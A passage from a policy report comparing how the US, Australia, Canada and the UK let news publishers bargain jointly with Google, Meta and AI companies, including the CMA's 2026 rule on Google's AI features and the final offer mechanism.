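The Technology Policy Institute's *Note to Congress*, written about an earlier version of the bill, calls such an exemption a government-sanctioned cartel. It attributes publishers' decline to the internet itself, not to Google or Facebook, and argues that extra income for established newspapers could discourage new ways of funding news.

The argument about the internet is largely right about lost advertising, but it does not show that AI companies pay a competitive price for the articles they use today. The argument about experimentation has more support, because publishers have created the ILC without an exemption and technology firms have developed several ways for websites to charge crawlers. But the ILC has only one customer, a friendly one, and has not yet shown that voluntary licensing works with a dominant buyer.

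Public Knowledge argues that the bill would mainly benefit large publishers. It notes that the staff limit excluded only three newspaper publishers, while Sinclair, a broadcaster with about 13,000 employees, could take part. It also says the bill shut out organisations earning less than $100,000 a year. These criticisms concern a 2024 draft and are only partly true of the 2023 text, which let in some smaller publishers and denied arbitration to groups with broadcasters. The voting rule also favoured small members. But larger publishers would still have the most valuable articles to withhold, so the others would depend on their cooperation.

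#### Copyright and fair use

Public Knowledge also fears that the JCPA would expand copyright by making platforms pay for links or for training. US law permits some copying without permission as "fair use". In 2025, the first two rulings in authors' cases against AI companies found that training on the authors' books was fair use.

The bill states that it does not change copyright law, but this only partly answers the objection. An arbitration panel could still make a platform pay for access even if copyright law allowed the copying without a licence. Congress could reduce this problem by limiting arbitration to uses that need a licence, but the parties would have to resolve the fair use dispute first.

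An exemption without arbitration would give publishers much less. They could bargain and block crawlers jointly, but an AI company that already had their articles and a good fair use defence might see no reason to pay.

#### Content moderation

Platforms sometimes remove or demote articles that break their rules on hate speech or false information. Public Knowledge thinks they would do this less under the JCPA because they would fear being accused of discriminating against a publisher's views. The bill restricts such claims to discrimination connected with the negotiations, so it would not have banned moderation in general. But a publisher whose ranking fell during a dispute could allege retaliation, and a cautious platform might well leave a harmful article alone to avoid a lawsuit.

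#### Alternatives to an exemption

Public Knowledge is open to some forms of joint licensing. Its *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* describes extended collective licensing, the system Denmark uses, as a promising way to help small publishers. The group favours a voluntary version with government oversight, which would protect participating AI companies from lawsuits. Prices would still be set jointly, so the scheme would need much the same safeguards against market power as an antitrust exemption.

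The group also suggests requiring companies such as Google and Microsoft to separate their AI crawlers from their search crawlers. A publisher could then decide on its own to refuse AI use without losing search traffic. This would remove much of Google's leverage without allowing competing publishers to agree on a price, though a small publisher would still have little chance of negotiating a good deal by itself.

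## Australia and Canada: bargaining together with legal permission

Australia and Canada both let news publishers negotiate jointly with technology companies, which the US Congress has not done. Both have also passed laws to make those companies pay for news. Permission to bargain jointly protects publishers from competition law, but the technology companies can still refuse. A duty to bargain or pay puts pressure on them even if every publisher negotiates alone. In both countries the two measures mostly arrived together, so their effects are easy to confuse.

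### Australia's exemption for small businesses

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's competition regulator, introduced a class exemption for collective bargaining in 2021. It lets businesses that meet its conditions bargain together without individual approval. According to the ACCC's *Collective bargaining class exemption Guidelines* (2021), a business qualifies if its turnover was less than A$10 million (a little over £5 million) in the financial year before it joined the bargaining group. The ACCC said at the launch that this covers more than 98% of Australian businesses.

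The group sends the regulator a one-page form and gives the buyer a copy at first contact. There is no fee, protection starts immediately, and the exemption runs until 30 June 2030. The group can have any number of members and can approach a buyer of any size, so 200 small newspapers could jointly ask OpenAI for a licence. Members may share only the sensitive information they reasonably need for the negotiation, so they could discuss what to charge OpenAI but not what to charge their own subscribers.

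OpenAI could refuse to negotiate with the group, or insist on talking to each newspaper separately. The newspapers could not respond by jointly withholding their articles, because the exemption does not cover boycotts. The ACCC acknowledges that collective bargaining by small businesses can be ineffective if the buyer refuses to negotiate and the businesses cannot threaten a boycott.

### SPUR's founders and the size limit

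None of SPUR's five founders would qualify. The BBC has an annual income of more than £5 billion, and the Guardian's publisher takes in more than £250 million. The Financial Times and the Telegraph are also far above the limit. Sky News would have to count the turnover of Comcast, the American media group that owns Sky, because a business must include companies that control it or that it controls, even those overseas.

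The same rule excludes the Guardian's Australian edition, however small its local turnover. The publishers that have joined SPUR's board since February, such as Mediahuis and the owner of the Daily Mail, are also much too large.

Many of SPUR's smaller members, including most of the 120 publishers in the Independent Community News Network, would probably qualify under a similar British rule. They would have to keep the founders out of their bargaining group, because members that negotiate alongside a business they know to be too large may lose their protection. But the size limit does not apply to a representative that is not a member of the group, so a trade association could negotiate for a group of small publishers as long as it did not pass sensitive information to other groups it represented.

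### Authorisation case by case

Larger businesses can ask the ACCC to authorise their plan. The regulator may agree if the likely public benefit outweighs the likely harm. Anyone can apply, and the fee is A$7,500, though the regulator can reduce or waive it. A final decision normally takes up to six months, but the ACCC can allow negotiations to begin sooner.

On 22 April 2021, Country Press Australia, which then represented 81 publishers of 160 regional newspapers, applied to the ACCC for permission to negotiate jointly with Facebook and Google over payment for news on their platforms. The ACCC gave interim permission a week later and final authorisation in August. The main reasons given in the ACCC's *Country Press Australia can collectively bargain with Google and Facebook* (2021) were that joint negotiation would probably cut costs, give small publishers more say over the terms, and help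 to sustain regional news. The ACCC expected no significant harm to competition between the newspapers. In its draft decision, the ACCC (2021) had also said that joint negotiation should reduce some of the imbalance of power between local papers and the two companies.

The authorisation has limits that would matter in any negotiation over AI:

- It covers only Facebook and Google, so it does not protect joint talks with OpenAI.
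- Members may exchange information about these negotiations, but the authorisation does not cover wider cooperation on prices.
- Each publisher can choose whether to take part.
- It does not include a boycott.
- It expires on 27 August 2031.

There is no boycott because Country Press Australia did not propose one. The ACCC can authorise a boycott if it is satisfied that the public would benefit overall.

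The ACCC approved a similar application from commercial radio stations in October 2021, but in June 2026 it refused to let Screen Producers Australia negotiate model contract terms with broadcasters and streaming services (Digital Policy Alert, *Competition and Consumer Commission issued determination denying authorisation for Screen Producers Australia*, 2026). The refusal should matter to SPUR, which may also draft model contract terms, although it has not proposed to negotiate them jointly.

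### The News Media Bargaining Code

Australia's third route combines permission with a duty on the buyer. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Act* (2021) lets a minister bring a digital platform under the Code by "designating" it. The minister must consider whether the platform has much more bargaining power than Australian news businesses, and whether it has already contributed significantly to the news industry through deals.

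A designated platform must negotiate in good faith with any registered news business that asks. If they have not agreed after three months, they must go to mediation. If that fails, the news business can take a dispute about payment to arbitration. Each side then submits one figure for two years of payments, and the panel normally has to choose one of the two. Like the proposed US exemption, this rule gives both sides a reason to make moderate offers. But an Australian panel can adjust the more reasonable figure if both offers would seriously harm consumers or the supply of news.

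The Act authorises registered news businesses to make arrangements with one another "for the purposes of negotiating" with a designated platform. It sets no upper limit on their size. It does not mention boycotts, so publishers would take a serious risk by treating a joint refusal to supply news as part of the negotiation.

Not all British publishers could register, because a news business must operate predominantly in Australia and mainly serve Australian audiences. The Australian Government's *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code*, the memorandum that accompanied the bill, gives the example of a British news organisation with an Australian page but no Australian newsroom, which would fail this test. The Guardian's Australian edition has a newsroom in Australia, so it is much more likely to pass.

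| Australian route | Who can use it | Does it permit a joint boycott? | Must the buyer negotiate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class exemption | Businesses with turnover under A$10 million | No | No |
| Authorisation | Anyone, with the ACCC's approval | Only if the ACCC approves it | No |
| Bargaining Code | Registered Australian news businesses | The Act does not mention it | Yes, if the minister has designated it |

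A fourth procedure, notification, allows joint bargaining. Each member must expect to do less than A$3 million of business a year with the buyer, unless a higher limit applies to its industry. Protection begins after 14 days, or 60 if the plan includes a boycott, unless the ACCC objects.

### What publishers gained in Australia

The government does not appear to have designated any platform, so the Code's permission to bargain jointly and its arbitration system have never taken effect. This is why Country Press Australia needed an authorisation.

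The threat of designation still produced deals. Facebook removed news from its Australian service in February 2021, while parliament was considering the bill, then restored it and began to sign contracts. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) puts the number of agreements at around 36, including one that covers 24 small publishers. Rod Sims, who chaired the ACCC at the time, later estimated their combined value at more than A$200 million a year. The contracts are confidential, so this figure is hard to check.

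Country Press Australia reached a three-year deal in principle with Facebook within about four months of its interim authorisation. Sims said that bargaining together had made the deal possible, and that the deal showed the Code had given platforms a reason to sign. Both explanations are plausible, because Facebook would have found 81 separate negotiations tedious and might not have negotiated at all without the threat of arbitration.

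Small publishers therefore gained from bargaining together, at least by getting deals that many would have struggled to get alone. It is not known whether they also got a better price, because nobody has published what comparable newspapers received separately. Other publishers got nothing from one or both platforms. Facebook refused to negotiate with The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, and even with SBS, a national public broadcaster.

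In March 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that it would not renew its Australian deals, which press reports valued at about A$70 million a year. Meta could avoid the Code by removing news again, and the government did not designate it. Country Press Australia still had the ACCC's permission to negotiate as a group, but Meta did not have to negotiate with it.

### Canada's Online News Act

Canada's parliament passed the Online News Act in June 2023, and the law took effect that December. It requires the largest platforms that carry news to bargain with Canadian news businesses. The duty applies to any platform that meets the tests in the law and its regulations, which in practice meant Google and Meta. Under Australia's Code, by contrast, a minister must first choose the platform.

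Canada's Online News Act lets eligible news businesses bargain individually or as a group. It sets out 90 days of negotiation and 120 days of mediation, followed by arbitration in which the panel chooses one side's final offer. It exempts group bargaining from the parts of Canada's Competition Act that restrict agreements between competitors. The exemption applies only to bargaining under the Online News Act, so it would not cover an agreement on subscription prices, and it would be unsafe to read it as permission for a general boycott.

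The Act also lets the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the broadcasting regulator, exempt a platform from this process if the platform has already agreed to pay news businesses fairly.

#### Google's payment

Google threatened to remove links to Canadian news from its search results. In November 2023 it instead agreed with the government to pay C$100 million (about £55 million) a year, rising with inflation. The government had earlier estimated that its draft regulations would require Google to pay about C$172 million. The CRTC granted Google a five-year exemption in October 2024.

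Google pays the money to a single organisation, the Canadian Journalism Collective, which began distributing it in 2025. Private broadcasters can receive up to 30% and the public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, up to 7%. The rest, at least 63%, goes to newspapers and online publishers. Within each category, the collective divides the money according to how many journalists each business employs.

This is fairly generous to small publishers, because a local paper gets the same rate per journalist as a national one. Government officials predicted about C$17,000 a year for each journalist at a newspaper or online publisher, so a paper with five would receive about C$85,000 without having to negotiate. But a business normally needs at least two journalists to qualify, which excludes many one-person local news sites.

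Google's C$100 million payment in Canada is weak evidence for joint bargaining, although it goes through one collective. The government and Google settled the amount before Google chose the organisation that would distribute it. Google chose between two rival candidates and passed over the one backed by the main newspaper and broadcasting associations. Publishers bargaining jointly would not normally let the buyer choose their representative. Not all of the money was new, since Google already had private deals with some Canadian publishers.

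#### Meta's removal of news

Meta avoided bargaining under Canada's Online News Act by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in the country, starting in August 2023. Publishers lost readers and the payments that the government had hoped Meta would make, which officials had estimated at C$62 million a year.

A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Almost a third of the local outlets that had been active on social media had stopped posting. National brands could partly rely on readers who came directly to their websites, but many local papers had depended on Facebook to reach people. A small paper's share of Google's money might not make up for the loss if it had few journalists and a large Facebook following.

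### Permission and pressure

Five cases from the two countries help to separate the effect of permission from that of a duty, or the threat of one.

| Publishers and platform | Could they bargain jointly? | Pressure on the platform | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Australian publishers and Google, 2021 | They mostly negotiated alone | Threat of designation | Individual deals |
| Country Press Australia and Facebook, 2021 | Yes | Threat of designation | A three-year deal in principle |
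| Country Press Australia and Meta, 2024 | Yes | Weak, because Meta could remove news | Meta stopped renewing deals |
| Canadian publishers and Google, 2023 | Yes | A legal duty, and Google wanted to keep news | C$100 million a year |
| Canadian publishers and Meta, 2023 | Yes | A legal duty that Meta could avoid | No payment and no news on Meta's platforms |

Platforms under pressure paid large publishers that had not bargained jointly, while Meta, once it was prepared to do without news, paid nothing to two groups that had permission to bargain together. Whether platforms paid at all therefore seems to have depended on pressure. Joint bargaining helped small publishers share in the money by making them worth the cost of a contract.

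A handful of cases cannot prove this. Google and Meta also differ in ways unrelated to the law, since people often use a search engine to find news but mostly visit Facebook for other reasons. But Denmark's experience also supports it, because publishers there can negotiate collectively and still have not persuaded OpenAI to sign.

An AI company may be harder to pressure than Google. Leaving news out of an assistant's answers would make the assistant less useful for questions about current events, but might matter little to someone who uses it to write software. If a duty applied only to companies that use news, some AI developers could avoid it as Meta did, by dropping news.

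### The News Bargaining Incentive

Australia's new law tries to stop platforms from avoiding payment by removing news. Parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive on 20 August 2026, and it came into force a week later. It taxes large search and social media companies, which can reduce the tax by signing deals with news businesses. Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, emphasises that the companies must pay whether or not they carry any news.

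The charge applies to companies with more than A$250 million a year in Australian digital advertising revenue. Stan and AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026) both put it at 2.5% of that revenue, but *Coalition secures stronger deal for Australian journalism*, a page by opposition senator Sarah Henderson, gives 2.75%.

A company needs deals with at least eight news businesses to cancel the whole charge. Payments to large publishers reduce the charge by A$1.50 per dollar, and payments to small or medium-sized publishers reduce it by A$2 per dollar. No single deal can cancel more than a quarter of the charge.

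Suppose a platform earns a steady A$1 billion a year from Australian advertising. At 2.5%, its charge is A$25 million. It could cancel this by paying large publishers a total of about A$16.7 million or smaller ones A$12.5 million, so signing deals saves it money. But it could sign four large publishers for A$4.125 million each, which would cancel A$24.75 million of the charge. To cancel the rest, it would need to pay four small publishers only A$125,000 in total, or about A$31,000 each. An analysis on State of Digital Publishing also criticises the possibility that four companies could receive 99% of the money.

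UTS concludes that the bargaining part of the scheme mainly helps large media companies, and that most small ones will depend on what the government collects from platforms that do not sign enough deals. The government had forecast that the scheme would bring in A$200 million to A$250 million a year in total. If the platforms sign enough deals to cancel the charge, the government will have nothing to distribute.

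A publisher must normally be on an official register to receive a share of the tax, and registration requires annual revenue of more than A$150,000. About 35% of the roughly 200 members of the Local and Independent News Association earn less, though the government has promised a separate grants programme for such publishers. Australian Associated Press, which supplies news to other publishers, will receive 5% of the tax collected.

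Country Press Australia welcomed the requirement for eight deals, up from four in the original draft. Its members' existing authorisation lets them negotiate jointly with Google and Meta, but not with TikTok or LinkedIn, which the tax also targets. To bargain jointly with those two, members with turnover under A$10 million could use the class exemption, while larger ones would probably need a new authorisation.

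The Incentive is too new to have measurable results. It applies from the 2025–26 financial year, and a platform must finalise its deals before its own reporting period ends. For a company that reports by calendar year, the next deadline is 31 December 2026.

### Whether the rules cover AI companies

The Incentive does not cover AI platforms, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). Google and Meta both develop AI, but the tax depends on their advertising revenue, not on how much news their AI systems use. OpenAI can use Australian journalism without coming under the scheme. The government plans to deal with AI separately, but UTS argues that it could have included AI in the same package.

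The Bargaining Code is more flexible because it does not define a digital platform. The memorandum says the term should include search engines, social media and "other digital content aggregators". A minister could plausibly designate an AI assistant that shows extracts from articles or links to them. It would be much harder to apply the Code to a company that only trains models on news, because arbitration concerns payment for making news available on a service.

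The class exemption is the most useful Australian rule for dealing with AI companies because it does not restrict who the buyer is. Small publishers could use it now to approach OpenAI or Anthropic. Larger publishers could apply for authorisation, and the ACCC would have to decide whether the reasons it gave for Country Press Australia also apply to AI licensing.

Canada's regulations limit the Online News Act to search engines and social media services with at least C$1 billion in global revenue and 20 million monthly users in Canada. ChatGPT may have enough users, but the government would probably need to change the regulations before it could confidently treat a general AI assistant as a search engine. Google's AI summaries appear in a search engine the Act covers, but publishers were still asking Canada to address them in October 2026.

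Canadian publishers have relied on copyright law against OpenAI instead. In November 2024, a group including The Globe and Mail, CBC/Radio-Canada and the publisher of the Toronto Star sued the company in Ontario for using their journalism without permission. A year later, the court ruled that it could hear the case but did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed their copyright.

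## The UK alternatives: rules for Google and a possible exemption

Unlike Australia and Canada, the UK has no law that makes technology companies bargain with news publishers or pay for news, but it can regulate the largest technology companies individually. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity if the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity. The CMA can then set rules, called conduct requirements, for that company alone and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

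The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025. On 3 June 2026 it imposed a rule on how Google's AI products use publishers' content.

### What Google must do

Google's AI features draw on pages that its search crawler collects, so publishers that wanted to appear in search results had little say over how Google's AI used their work. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold their content from AI Overviews and AI Mode while remaining in ordinary search results. The opt-out covers grounding and training, including fine-tuning. Google must also let publishers withhold their content from its AI products outside search, such as Gemini.

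Google does not have to offer publishers separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because the CMA thought more controls might make the decision too complicated. Publishers will be able to withhold individual pages, and Google has until early March 2027 to introduce that option for grounding in search. Most of the other duties took effect in early December 2026.

Google may not penalise a publisher for opting out by ranking it lower in ordinary results or displaying its pages differently there. The rule protects publishers based in any country when Google shows answers to users in the UK. The CMA also added a provision against retaliation abroad, since Google could otherwise punish a British publisher in its American search results.

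When Google uses an article in an AI answer, it must take reasonable steps to credit the article clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach it. Google can still take design and the user's experience into account, so a publisher cannot demand a particular kind of link. The CMA dropped a reference to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer, partly because such sources are hard to identify, a difficulty that SPUR's tracking standard also faces.

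Google must also tell publishers how often their content appears in its AI search features and how often users click on it. It must label visits that come from those features, so publishers can check whether these readers stay or subscribe. This is less than SPUR wants, because Google does not have to report every time it grounds an answer in an article.

The opt-out has other limits. Google does not have to remove content from models it has already trained. It is not allowed to get around an opt-out by paying another company to crawl the site, but it can use open-source datasets that contain the same articles, so publishers still have a reason to ask archives such as Common Crawl to remove their work.

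Many publishers, including the BBC and the Guardian, wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA thought this would be about as effective as better controls but would place a less proportionate burden on Google.

The rule gives publishers no right to payment, and it does not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or any other AI company. Google complained that it could face heavier restrictions than its closest AI rivals. The difference arises because the law lets the CMA impose conduct requirements only on companies it has designated.

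### How an opt-out changes a publisher's bargaining position

A publisher's threat to withhold its articles is more convincing if it can afford to carry it out. Suppose again that the Albion, the Beacon and the Courier each earn £100,000 a month from readers who arrive through Google. If the Albion had to leave Google Search to keep its articles out of AI answers, it would lose the whole £100,000. With the opt-out, its income might look like this (the figures are invented):

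| Who opts out of Google's AI features | Albion's monthly income from Google readers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | £100,000 |
| Only the Albion | £90,000 |
| Only the Beacon and the Courier | £125,000 |
| All three | £115,000 |

If the Albion opts out alone, it loses the readers who would have clicked on its links in AI answers. If all three opt out, more people open their articles because Google's answers are less useful.

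Opting out alone now costs the Albion £10,000 instead of £100,000, so Google has more reason to take the threat seriously. But the Albion, the Beacon and the Courier each still earn £10,000 more by staying in, whatever the other two do. All three are therefore likely to stay in, although each would earn £15,000 more if they all opted out.

The newspapers could solve this problem by agreeing to opt out together, but the CMA's rule does not permit such an agreement. The agreement would carry the same legal risk as any other joint block.

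The Albion might do better by leaving on its own if the figures were different, for example if AI answers took away many of its readers and sent few back. An exclusive investigation would also strengthen its position. Once Google offers page-level controls, the Albion could withhold the investigation and leave its football results in.

The new controls could also help publishers estimate how much traffic they lose to AI answers. The Albion could withhold half of its recipe pages from AI answers for a month and compare their traffic with the rest, much as Google tested the value of Danish news.

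The CMA applied the rule to foreign publishers partly so that a British publisher that opts out would not lose traffic to rivals that could not. The publisher could still lose traffic to rivals that choose to stay in. Some respondents to the CMA's consultation warned that AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers may feel unable to opt out. The CMA still expects the rule to reduce the imbalance of power, and plans to monitor how many publishers opt out and whether Google signs more deals. Most of the duties are only days old, so there is little evidence either way.

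### The final offer mechanism

If publishers still cannot get a fair price, the CMA could impose a further rule requiring Google to trade on fair and reasonable terms. The 2024 Act provides a last resort for enforcing such a rule, called the final offer mechanism. The CMA's *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance* describes how it would work:

1. The CMA imposes a requirement to trade on fair and reasonable terms.
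2. If it suspects a breach, it investigates and normally reports its findings within six months.
3. If it finds a breach, it makes an enforcement order.
4. The company breaks that order by failing to agree fair payment terms.
5. The CMA concludes that its other powers could not solve the problem within a reasonable time.
6. It asks each side for a final offer, and can share information between them to help them prepare.
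7. It chooses one of the offers and orders the company to comply with it.

The CMA has six months from the start of the sixth step to make its choice, and can take up to three more for special reasons. The process could therefore easily last more than a year after the CMA had written the rule. The News Media Association, which represents British newspapers, asked the CMA in 2024 to speed up enforcement when a company simply refuses to engage.

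Publishers cannot use the June rule to start the final offer mechanism. Section 38 of the Act allows the mechanism only after the company has broken an order that enforces a duty to trade on fair and reasonable terms, and the June rule contains no such duty.

#### An example with two offers

The CMA has no fixed formula for a fair price. *Platforms and content providers, including news publishers* (2021), which the CMA wrote with Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, suggests a method. The regulators would add up what both sides gain from the use of the content and subtract what it costs them. They would then divide this joint value as the two sides might if the platform did not have much more bargaining power than the publisher.

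Suppose Google's AI answers bring news publishers £10 million a year from clicks but cost them £25 million from readers who no longer visit. The publishers lose £15 million overall. Using the news costs Google £5 million, but the two sides disagree about how much Google gains. If they split the joint value equally, the payment depends on whose estimate is right:

| Who makes the estimate | Google's gain before costs | Joint value | Payment to publishers |
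|---|---|---|---|
| Google | £20m | £0 | £15m |
| The CMA | £60m | £40m | £35m |
| Publishers | £80m | £60m | £45m |

On the CMA's estimate, a payment of £35 million would leave each side £20 million better off than if Google did not use the news. If Google offers £15 million and the publishers ask for £45 million, the publishers' figure is closer to £35 million, so it will probably win. Google could have won by offering £28 million. The UK government's *Final offer mechanism* (2023) says the aim is to encourage sincere offers.

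Under its guidance, the CMA will assess the strength of each side's evidence and method when choosing an offer, not only which number is closer, so a moderate offer with poor calculations could lose. If only one side makes an offer, the CMA will choose that one, so Google could not block a decision by staying silent.

The gap between £20 million and £80 million reflects a disagreement over which benefits to count. Google and Facebook told the regulators that only advertising shown with the content should count. Publishers also wanted to include the data that platforms collect and the users that news attracts. The CMA and Ofcom preferred the publishers' broader approach as a starting point, even though the additional benefits are harder to measure.

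They also suggested calculating the joint value once for all news publishers and then dividing the publishers' share among them. This would make it harder for Google to offer small papers worse terms, and publishers would get some of the benefit of joint bargaining without agreeing a price with one another.

A final offer order would set the price of using news, but the CMA might not be able to make Google keep using it. If Google valued news at less than the price the CMA chose, it might leave news out of its AI answers, as Meta removed news from its services in Canada.

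### Whether publishers can make one offer together

Section 39 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the CMA invite several publishers to submit a single offer. The publishers must be able to act jointly and, if they have separate deals, it must be possible for the same payment terms to apply to all of them. The terms can be a common formula, so the Guardian and a local weekly would not have to receive the same amount.

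The CMA, not publishers, decides whether to invite a joint offer. In its guidance, the CMA says it will consider differences in the publishers' bargaining power and in what they supply. The News Media Association wanted the publishers' wishes to be the main consideration. The final guidance mentions those wishes only in a footnote, as something the CMA is likely to take into account.

Section 39 does not mention the Chapter I prohibition, and neither does the guidance on joint offers. It would be strange for the CMA to invite publishers to agree on a price and then fine them for discussing it, but publishers would be unwise to treat the invitation as a general exemption. The exclusion for agreements that the law requires would not apply, because the CMA invites publishers to take part but does not require them to. The invitation also would not cover talks held before it arrived, a joint refusal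 to supply articles, or a discussion of what to charge OpenAI.

An anonymous *Response to Consultation on the Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance* warned that discussing a joint offer could involve sharing competitively sensitive information, and that the cost of legal safeguards might put businesses off. It asked the CMA to explain what precautions to take.

Publishers can appoint someone to act for them in the process. An independent negotiator could collect each publisher's figures in confidence and draft the offer, so rivals would learn only the final terms. SPUR's board would be a poor choice because its members would see information they could use in their own negotiations.

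### Where the CMA's work on payment stands

The CMA has not yet required Google to pay publishers. Its June 2025 plan gave early priority to publishers' control over AI use and left fair payment in a second category for further consideration, according to *Broken News*, a commentary by the law firm Hausfeld. The publisher DMG Media and the consumer group Which? later asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms.

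When it imposed the June rule, the CMA said it would bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" if needed. It does not appear to have proposed a payment rule by early December 2026. The CMA has good reason to wait and see whether the opt-out leads to deals, but the delay hurts publishers.

### Eben's critique of using competition law

Magali Eben, a competition law academic at the University of Glasgow, questions how much this kind of regulation can achieve. CREATe's *Bargaining through competition law* (2026) introduces her working paper on the Google rule. She asks whether competition authorities are trying to reshape negotiations without fully accounting for the rights each side will eventually have under copyright law.

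The CMA describes its rule as independent of copyright policy. Google must obey the opt-out whether or not copyright law requires a licence, but payment would be harder to separate from copyright. The 2021 advice suggested paying only for content that UK copyright protects, and noted that the law was uncertain about some short extracts. If Parliament allowed AI companies to train on news without a licence, publishers would also have a weaker claim to payment for training.

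Eben also doubts that competition law can solve what she sees as a structural problem in paying for news and culture in the age of AI. The CMA and Ofcom had already written that a code of conduct would not address publishers' wider difficulties, and they expected the direct financial gains to be a fairly small percentage of publishers' advertising revenue. That estimate predates ChatGPT, so AI licensing could be worth more.

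Her criticism is a good reason not to expect too much from the CMA, but the Google rule still has some value. The CMA can stop Google from using its position in search to impose terms on publishers, even if newspapers would remain short of money.

### Routes to an exemption

The June rule and the final offer mechanism leave the Chapter I prohibition in place for most joint bargaining. The government could relax the prohibition in two ways without a new Act of Parliament. Informal guidance from the CMA could also reassure publishers, but it would not change the law.

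#### A block exemption order

Under section 6 of the Competition Act 1998, the Secretary of State can exempt a category of agreements if the CMA recommends it. Publishers would then no longer have to justify each agreement separately. However, the CMA can recommend a category only if its agreements are likely to meet the four conditions in section 9, which are the same conditions an individual agreement must meet to be exempt.

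An existing block exemption lets competing bus and train companies offer joint tickets, such as a travelcard valid on several companies' services. Each company must remain free to set fares for its own tickets. Like a travelcard, a joint news licence gives the buyer something no single company can offer.

Small publishers could make a reasonable case for an order of this kind. The order could cover groups of publishers below a certain turnover, as Australia's class exemption does. It could also require that members stay free to sell alone, and exclude boycotts. The savings from replacing hundreds of small negotiations would help AI companies as well as publishers.

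An order that covered SPUR's founders would be much harder to justify. The Guardian and the Financial Times have already negotiated AI deals alone, so a joint price is unlikely to be indispensable. The CMA would also have to recommend a kind of exemption it advised against in 2021.

#### A public policy exclusion

Paragraph 7 of Schedule 3 to the Competition Act lets the Secretary of State exclude agreements from the Chapter I prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The CMA does not have to recommend the exclusion, and the agreements do not have to meet the section 9 conditions. An exclusion could therefore protect a price set jointly by national newspapers.

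The government used this power in March 2020, when panic buying at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic emptied supermarket shelves. Its order let supermarkets coordinate on matters such as stock, opening hours and deliveries, but not share information about their costs or prices.

The groceries order is a weak precedent for AI bargaining, which is mainly about price. It also dealt with a sudden emergency, whereas publishers want help with a long-term change in their market. They could argue that the loss of local journalism is serious enough to justify an exclusion, and that AI companies may set lasting terms before Parliament acts.

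Publishers were in severe difficulty in 2020 too. According to the News Media Association's *NMA Response to the Call for Evidence* (2020), at least 61 print titles suspended publication during the crisis, and some of the smallest lost up to 80% of their advertising revenue. The government made similar orders that year for dairy producers, health services and ferries to the Isle of Wight, but not for news publishers. This suggests that the threshold for an order is high, although publishers do not appear to have asked for one.

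If the government chose this route, it could limit the order to negotiations with Google over AI, set an end date and require publishers to report their agreements. Such an order would be easier to defend than a general exclusion for the news industry.

#### Informal guidance from the CMA

Since 2023, competitors planning an environmental agreement have been able to discuss it with the CMA before carrying it out. The CMA does not expect to fine businesses that consult it, disclose the relevant facts and deal with any concerns it raises. It has advised the Fairtrade Foundation, for example, on a plan for supermarkets to make long-term commitments to buy Fairtrade products.

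This policy covers agreements with environmental aims, so AI licensing does not qualify. The CMA could create a similar policy for news. SPUR can already write to the CMA under the regulator's general offer to businesses. Guidance would be most useful for projects that are probably lawful but not certain to be, such as a neutral paper on pricing methods or a template contract without a price.

Reassurance from the CMA would do little to protect a joint fee. An AI company could still sue for damages, and a court could disagree with the CMA about the agreement. The CMA is also unlikely to offer reassurance for an agreement it would normally treat as price-fixing.

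### What UK bodies have asked for

None of the main UK submissions and reports on platforms and publishers appears to have made a competition law exemption its central demand. The Cairncross Review, a 2019 government-commissioned report on journalism, did not favour collective bargaining. According to the CMA and Ofcom, the review raised concerns that publishers would struggle to agree, that an attempt in Germany had shown doubtful benefits, and that higher prices could harm small companies and start-ups.

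The two regulators reached a similar conclusion in their advice, which the government published in May 2022 (Ofcom, *Advice to government on digital platforms and news publishers*, 2022). They accepted that joint bargaining would save time and help small publishers, but feared that publishers would share price-sensitive information and then compete less for readers or advertisers. They called an exemption "disproportionate to the problem", especially as publishers could already negotiate through collective licensing bodies.

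The regulators wrote this when they expected a code of conduct to secure fair payment from the largest platforms. The CMA has still not imposed a payment rule, so the regulators' case against an exemption is now weaker. Their concern about price-sensitive information has not weakened, because SPUR has since brought many of the same competitors together to discuss AI licensing.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee came closer to supporting joint bargaining in its 2020 report *Breaking News?*, which recommended a mandatory bargaining code modelled on the one Australia was developing. Australia's code permits joint negotiation, but it appealed to publishers mainly because it could force platforms to bargain.

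In its 2020 submission, the News Media Association asked for a way to secure payment, a duty on platforms to carry and promote trusted news, and compensation for publishers that platforms had harmed. In 2024 it supported joint final offers but did not list an exemption among its main requests. Its priorities make sense given what happened in Australia and Canada, where pressure on the platforms seems to have mattered more than permission to bargain jointly.

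Publishers also focused on Google's obligations when the CMA consulted on the June rule. The Financial Times and the Guardian wanted separate controls for training and grounding. DMG Media wanted Google to ask for consent before using articles in AI, rather than require publishers to opt out. Two other respondents, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, proposed a mandatory licensing scheme because they thought publishers would lack the bargaining power to make good use of an opt-out.
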